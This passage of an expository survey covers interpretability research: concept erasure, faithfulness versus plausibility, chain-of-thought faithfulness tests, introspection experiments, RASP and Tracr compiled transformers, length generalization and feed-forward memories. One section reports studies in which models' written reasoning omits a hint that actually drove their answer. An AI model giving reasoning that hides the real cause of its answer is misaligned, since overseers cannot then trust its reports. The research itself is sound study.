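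This is strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. A predictor that ignores context and uses only the frequency of each token (a word or piece of a word) would need 2.66 bits on Pythia's data. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than that after scrubbing, so scrubbing had removed more than grammatical information. The size of the effect also depends on the eraser. SAL, a similar eraser that does not adjust for correlations between features, raised LLaMA 7B to 3.24 bits, which would have made part of speech look more than twice as important.

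None of these experiments had an independent measure of how much a concept matters to a model. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) provides one using synthetic texts. In one of its datasets, a simple causal model generates a disease and its symptoms, and GPT-4o writes a medical forum post that fits them. To measure a symptom's effect, Toker and colleagues change the symptom and have GPT-4o write the post again with the same outline and the same details of the writer's life. The true effect is the difference between the studied model's diagnoses for the two posts. An explanation method has to estimate this difference without access to the second post.

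LEACE did badly, with an average error of 0.65, where zero is perfect. It ranked the effects of two changes correctly 46 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The best method had an error of 0.36 and ranked effects correctly 75 per cent of the time. It finds the most similar existing post that has the changed symptom, judging similarity with a network trained on the diagnosis task. Toker and colleagues ran LEACE only on this dataset and only on open models, so the evidence is narrow. The result is also compatible with LEACE's guarantee, which covers only linear predictors. LEACE makes a vector neutral about headaches rather than making it describe a patient without one, which may partly explain the poor score.

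### Faithfulness and plausibility

LIBERTy measures how closely an explanation matches a model's behaviour. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had argued that researchers often confused this with persuasiveness. They called an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. The terms were not new, but many papers did not say which they were testing. In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

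They also argued that when an explanation helps people make better decisions, this is not evidence that it is faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. People also can't judge faithfulness directly, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

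Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests:

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should therefore stay much the same after a small change to the input that does not affect the decision.
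- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. This is the basis for heat maps, which score words by importance, and for tests that delete the top-scoring words to see whether the decision changes.

The model assumption fails even for simple programs. One program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n one by one, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. They always give the same answer, but accurate explanations would describe them differently. Under the model assumption, that difference would count as proof that the explanations are unfaithful.

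Researchers mostly used such tests to show that a method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because an explanation simplifies the model, so it must go wrong on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. They left open how to measure faithfulness, which is difficult because the model's true process is usually unknown, except in special cases such as transformers compiled from known programs.

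In a later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg introduced aligned faithfulness, which requires an explanation to identify the real causes of a decision and to match what people will take it to mean. For example, a model might base its decision only on a few words it selects, but if the selection encodes the answer, readers who take the words as evidence will be misled.

The 2020 definitions have spread well beyond the group. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), about a technique that describes a model's internal states in words, explicitly adopts the view that faithfulness comes in degrees. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) applies the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility to medicine.

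### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is usually plausible, but it may not accurately record how the model reached the answer. A common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B but its reasoning does not mention the hint, the reasoning counts as unfaithful.

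*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that this test is too strict. In its experiments on questions that take several steps to answer, other measures classified more than half of the "unfaithful" chains from some models as faithful. Giving models more computation for answering made mentions of the hint far more common, up to 90 per cent of cases in some settings. An unmentioned hint could also affect the answer through the written reasoning, so the text helped produce the answer even though it omitted the hint, which was the main reason for that answer.

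Agreement with other measures is reassuring only if those measures are sound. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that no gold standard for faithfulness exists and treats existing measures as proxies. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) tested such measures against known answers. They designed 13 tasks in which a model's output reveals intermediate steps the model must have computed, and used these tasks to label 3,066 chains of thought from ten models as faithful or not.

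Most measures did little better than chance and got worse on longer chains. The best one scored 0.70 on whole chains, meaning it would rank a faithful chain above an unfaithful one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best score on single steps was 0.59. Neither of these two measures carried over well to other settings, and both needed a lot of computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also criticised earlier benchmarks for using plausibility as a stand-in for faithfulness, a confusion Jacovi and Goldberg had described. The tasks Gur-Arieh and colleagues used are specialised, so the measures may do better or worse on ordinary questions.

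Even if a chain of thought affects the answer, people may misunderstand how. Mosh Levy (not Omer Levy of the word2vec paper), Elyoseph and Goldberg tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), citing the 2020 paper for the idea of a faithful explanation. They used chains of thought that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence and had the model rewrite a later one. If another language model judged that the later sentence's meaning had changed, they concluded that it depended on the deleted sentence.

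Eighty people then answered 50 questions each. In each question, they saw a marked sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences it depended on. They also saw how the marked sentence would begin if the correct earlier sentence were missing. The average score was 29 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 per cent. Neither AI experience nor a scientific background helped. On half the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40 per cent of the time.

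People scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1, clearly better than chance, and 20.9 per cent on Qwen-3, worse than chance. The definition of dependence is also very sensitive. In one question, about a man who runs sprints, the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Deleting that remark changed the model's next step, but not necessarily its arithmetic or its final answer. The experiment shows that people are poor at predicting how a model's text will continue after a deletion, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the model gave its answer.

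### Can models report their own states?

Some researchers have asked models directly about their internal states, and several have concluded that models can introspect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for that conclusion. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain, which they call privileged access. The model must also represent something about its own states, not just be affected by them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could be very accurate without monitoring itself in this sense.

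Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers have computed from its internal vectors. One such study, by Li Ji-An and colleagues, used short descriptions of good and bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before computing the internal direction that defined the task. The new direction was as much a part of the model's internal state as the old one, but it no longer matched any meaning in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

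In another study, the labels recorded how strongly a model favoured what it had learned in training over a false statement in the prompt. Simple linear probes, given only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted these labels at least as well as the models did. For Gemma 3-27B, the best probes scored 57 and 50 per cent on two versions of the task, while the model scored 48 and 42. The comparison was uneven, because the probes could learn from several hundred examples and the model had only 30, but it showed that the labels were partly predictable without access to the model's internal states.

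Singh and colleagues also revisited an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Lindsey added a vector for a concept to a Claude model's internal activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected "thought". It sometimes did, with few false alarms. Singh and colleagues used open models because nobody outside Anthropic could run the test on that Claude model. They also added a condition in which they left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

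Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt was odd. When the models could choose among "manipulated prompt", "injected thought" and "neither", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither". The simplest reading is that the models detected something unusual but could not identify its source. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models cannot introspect, and they think training could probably teach a model to distinguish an injected thought from a manipulated prompt.

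*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reached a more positive conclusion two months earlier. It introduced a benchmark meant to separate real self-knowledge from what an outsider could infer, and found that leading models had privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would behave. That would satisfy the first of Singh and colleagues' conditions but might not satisfy the second, because a model could predict its own answer by running the same computation that produces it. Singh and colleagues had raised this point about an earlier study, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. To settle the question, they want evidence from inside the network that a separate process monitors the rest.

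## Describing what a transformer computes

An explanation of a network is easier to check for faithfulness if there is a readable way to write down what the network does. For recurrent networks, researchers had the finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol. Two states are enough to track whether a string so far contains an even or odd number of 1s. A recurrent network also reads one symbol at a time, updating a vector after each one. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used this similarity in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) to extract automata from trained networks. They applied L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from answers about whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct, and used the trained network to supply the answers.

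Transformers had no such counterpart. A transformer processes all positions of its input at once, working layer by layer rather than symbol by symbol. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed a programming language, RASP, to serve as the counterpart.

### How RASP works

A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (0, 1, 2 and so on), and uses three kinds of operation to build others of the same length.

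RASP's first operation, select, takes two sequences, called keys and queries, and a comparison such as "equals" or "is less than". For each query position, it marks the key positions where the comparison holds. This corresponds to an attention pattern, which sets how much each position draws on the others. For each query position, aggregate then averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head does, except that RASP weights all marked positions equally. Element-wise operations, such as adding two sequences, work on each position separately, like a transformer's feed-forward layers. RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

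Here is how a RASP program reverses "abc":

| Operation | Result | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the first position | 1, 0, 0 | Input |
| Select all positions and average the marker | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Attention, layer 1 |
| Invert the average to get the length | 3, 3, 3 | Feed-forward, layer 1 |
| Compute length − position − 1 | 2, 1, 0 | Feed-forward, layer 1 |
| Select the position with that number and copy its token | c, b, a | Attention, layer 2 |

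Position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0. The program needs two layers because the second attention head cannot find the opposite end of the word without the length, which the first head computes. Heads in the same layer work in parallel from the same inputs, so the second head must be in a later layer.

Programs like this can also settle theoretical questions. Weiss and colleagues wrote one that uses a fixed number of layers and heads to check whether brackets are balanced, with any number of bracket types. Earlier constructions had covered only simplified versions of the problem.

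### Do trained transformers match the programs?

Weiss and colleagues tested their predictions on eight tasks. For each, they trained four transformers with the number of layers and heads that the RASP program required. The best of the four exceeded 99.5 per cent accuracy on every task except listing tokens by frequency, where it reached 96.0 per cent. They then trained smaller models on most of the tasks. The table gives average accuracies.

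| Task | Predicted layers, heads | Predicted size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2, 1 | 99.9% | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| Count tokens that share a frequency | 2, 2 | 99.0% | 40.5% | 83.5% |
| List tokens by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9% | 84.0% | 90.2% |
| Balance one type of bracket | 2, 1 | 99.3% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Balance two types of bracket | 3, 1 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 94.1% |
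| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The prediction for two types of bracket assumes an extra operation that RASP lacks. Reversal fits the theory very well, but the bracket tasks show only small drops and sorting shows almost none. The RASP program for sorting counts how many tokens are smaller than each one, then moves each token to its place. The one-layer transformers seem to use a shortcut. With only 100 possible tokens, a model can count how often each occurs and produce the sorted list from those counts. A RASP program therefore shows that a certain size is enough, but a smaller model may succeed with a different method.

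Even a transformer of the predicted size may not learn the program through ordinary training. In one trained to reverse its input, the second layer's attention matched the program exactly, but the first layer's attention favoured the last position instead of spreading evenly, so the model apparently computed the length another way. For three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues trained models to reproduce the program's attention patterns as well as its output. These models learned similar patterns and reached at least 99 per cent accuracy.

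### Tracr: models with a known answer

Weiss and colleagues' software worked out how many layers and heads a program needed, but not the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler from Google DeepMind that produces the weights. Tracr first works out which operations depend on which and what values each can produce. It then turns element-wise operations into feed-forward blocks and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, and assigns them to layers. Each intermediate result gets its own dimensions in the model's vectors, so results never overlap. For example, one program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Tracr turns it into a model with 14-dimensional vectors, in which one dimension records whether the current token is "x" and another holds the fraction.

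Researchers can run an interpretability method on a model compiled with Tracr and compare the method's explanation with the source program. Lindner and colleagues describe this as a test of faithfulness and cite Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 paper, so Tracr draws on two of the Bar-Ilan group's ideas. They call success on compiled models "a minimum bar" because these models are much tidier than trained ones.

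One of their experiments shows how easily the known answer can be lost. To make compiled models more realistic, they trained a projection that compressed the vectors into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for differing from the original model's output at each layer. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean the same direction). The compressed model encoded each token's target position differently.

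Later researchers have built larger tests from RASP and Tracr. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one collection of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and another of 86 programs with compiled models. The second, InterpBench, contains Tracr models retrained so that their weights look more natural while each part keeps its role.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of the InterpBench models to test AI agents. Each agent received the relevant parts of a model and some examples of its inputs and outputs. The agent then formed a hypothesis about each part, tested it by intervening on the model, and described the whole task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score for assigning parts to one of five roles, at 79 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described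 83 per cent of the tasks correctly. Describing the parts in detail was harder, and the top score was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started with sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. Using compiled programs made it less likely that the agents were recalling published explanations of well-known models.

Tracr can also produce models that behave identically but work differently. Jacovi and Goldberg had said that a test of explanations must allow for this possibility. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026), one compiled program detects "a" followed by "b" with a single joint rule, while another combines two separate checks. The two programs produced the same output at all 98 positions tested, so only a method that examines the models' internals can distinguish them.

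Compiled models also differ from current language models in design. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), RASP and Tracr assume features such as absolute position numbers and vectors without normalisation, which newer architectures have replaced. Language models may soon become an alternative to compilers for producing such models. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), leading language models read a game's source code and then directly wrote the weights of small networks that play it. One of these networks used 815 of its 20,486 weights. The language models scored higher when they wrote ordinary programs.

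### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

A transformer trained on short inputs may handle much longer ones or fail as soon as the length increases. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used RASP to predict which will happen. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to succeed on longer inputs if a short RASP program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out even shorter programs that work only on the training lengths.

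The original RASP was too permissive for this purpose because it allows any arithmetic on positions. A model that learns such arithmetic for 20 positions may not be able to apply it to the fiftieth. The restricted version, RASP-L, allows a program only to compare positions and to move to the next or previous one. The reversal program above breaks this rule because it subtracts each position from the length.

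Zhou and colleagues found short RASP-L programs for counting from one number to another, finding the most common token, sorting, and copying a string without repeated tokens. Transformers trained on these four tasks could also do them on inputs longer than those in training. Models that had learned to count in sequences of 60 or more numbers counted almost perfectly in sequences of 150. Addition, copying with repeated tokens, and parity (whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s) had no such program. On addition and parity, accuracy fell to chance on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training.

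The researchers decided what counted as a short program, and hindsight could have influenced their decisions. Their more convincing evidence comes from changing the tasks. Writing a sum from the last digit to the first, with labels to match up the digits, lets a short program handle the carrying. In this format, most models trained on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, even when the carry ran the whole length. Letting the model write down the running parity had a similar effect. But finding the most common token became harder when the model used intermediate steps that looked natural to people but required a longer program.

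Others then made the informal idea of a short program precise. Programs in C-RASP, Yang and Chiang's variant of RASP, count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved that transformers are guaranteed to succeed on longer inputs for any task a C-RASP program can express. The proof assumes an idealised form of learning. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that, under this assumption, models trained on ever longer inputs converge on the same algorithm.

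Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, connected this theory to finite automata by giving an exact test for whether C-RASP can express a language that a finite automaton recognises. One surprising result is that C-RASP cannot express the language of strings built from the blocks "ab" and "aabb". A running count of a's minus b's is 1 after both "a" and "aab", but only "a" can be followed by another "a", and no further counting of this kind separates the two cases.

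Replacing "aabb" with "bbaa" gives a language that C-RASP can express, unlike the original. The count is −1 after both "b" and "bba", but a second count can distinguish them. It adds one for each "b" read when the first count is −1 and subtracts one for each "a" read then. The second count is 0 after "b" and 1 after "bba", and returns to 0 at the end of the block.

Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on 125 languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed almost perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages within C-RASP, but collapsed soon after them on the others. The separation is striking, although the conditions were favourable, since the main results show the best successful run for each language and the models had no position embeddings.

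*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive one known. It also notes that the theory does not specify how long the training inputs must be, and that no procedure can compute a bound on that length for every C-RASP program. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) treats C-RASP programs as readable stand-ins for transformers and introduces the first automatic methods for checking the programs' properties and constructing them from examples.

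### Which program does training find?

The main limit of RASP is that a transformer may not learn the program that RASP shows it could run. Zhou and colleagues said that they were predicting behaviour and made no claim about the learned weights. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) was more sceptical. It expected large untrained transformers to mix many computations chaotically, which might make even a task with a short program hard to learn.

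Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, provide the best evidence on this so far. They worked in the opposite direction from Tracr, recovering programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrote a model's weights as an equivalent program in a RASP dialect, which requires replacing the model's normalisation steps with simpler linear ones. They then removed parts that made little difference to the output and replaced others with simple standard operations. For two models that found the most common character, this reduced the programs from 56 and 16,201,616 lines to three lines each.

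They counted a recovery as successful if the program agreed with the model on at least 90 per cent of inputs. Where models had generalized to longer inputs, recovery succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of the 14 formal languages. It failed for all six tasks and languages where models had not generalized. Some models therefore learn short RASP-like programs, though not always the ones people would write. The recovered sorting program, for example, repeatedly looks for the smallest number larger than the current one, unlike either the RASP program or the counting shortcut.

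Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a short program, because its training data are so varied, but they think it might contain such programs for particular tasks. One recovered program, which copies a string that has no repeated tokens, matches the "induction heads" that other researchers have found in real language models. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

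### What feed-forward layers store

The feed-forward layers make up a large part of the transformer, but RASP explains almost nothing about what they have learned in a trained language model, because its element-wise operations can be any function. Mor Geva, a collaborator of Goldberg's but not one of his doctoral students, is the central figure in a complementary line of research on what these layers learn.

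Geva, Roei Schuster, Jonathan Berant and Omer Levy described these layers as a kind of memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the vector at one position, and f is a simple nonlinear function. The layer compares each key kᵢ with x by taking their dot product. The better they match, the more of the corresponding value vᵢ the layer adds to its output. Geva and her co-authors conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the input and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow.

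The formula only restates what the layer does, and doesn't show whether people can interpret individual keys and values. The title of a later paper, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), suggests that they can. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to break a model's vectors into more readable components, called features. If the layer's own memories are almost as readable, much of that readable structure is already present in the model.

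In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, including Goldberg as last author, showed how to read the values. A language model scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of its final vector with that word's vector. Vocabulary projection applies the same operation to a value vector in an earlier layer, which gives a list of the words it promotes. If the dot product of a value with the vector for "doctor" is 0.5 and the key's match is 2, the value raises that word's score by 1. Ignoring normalisation and later layers, the odds of "doctor" relative to a word whose score is unchanged rise by a factor of about 2.7.

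Geva and colleagues found that the promoted words often formed a recognisable concept. They used this finding to control GPT-2's output and reduced its toxicity by almost 50 per cent. This is better evidence for their interpretation than a plausible list of words, because it shows that the interpretation can guide a successful intervention. They also reduced computation by 20 per cent on average with a rule for stopping before the last layer.

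*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces PISCES, a method that aims to remove a concept from a model by editing its parameters. The erasure methods discussed earlier instead change a model's representations as it runs. The paper's first author, Gur-Arieh, also led the tests of faithfulness measures described above.

A single parameter vector can mix several concepts, so deleting it would also remove concepts worth keeping. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to split the parameters into features, selects those tied to the target concept, and rebuilds the vectors without them. Vocabulary projection suits the selection step because a feature is a direction in the same space as the value vectors. For example, a feature that promotes mostly names of toxins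 is a candidate for removal when the target concept is biological toxins.

The survey reports that PISCES reduces accuracy on the target concept to near chance and damages other abilities less than competing methods do. As with erasure from representations, some of the knowledge may survive in another form. The PISCES paper also acknowledges that a tool for removing dangerous or copyrighted material could be used to censor legitimate knowledge.
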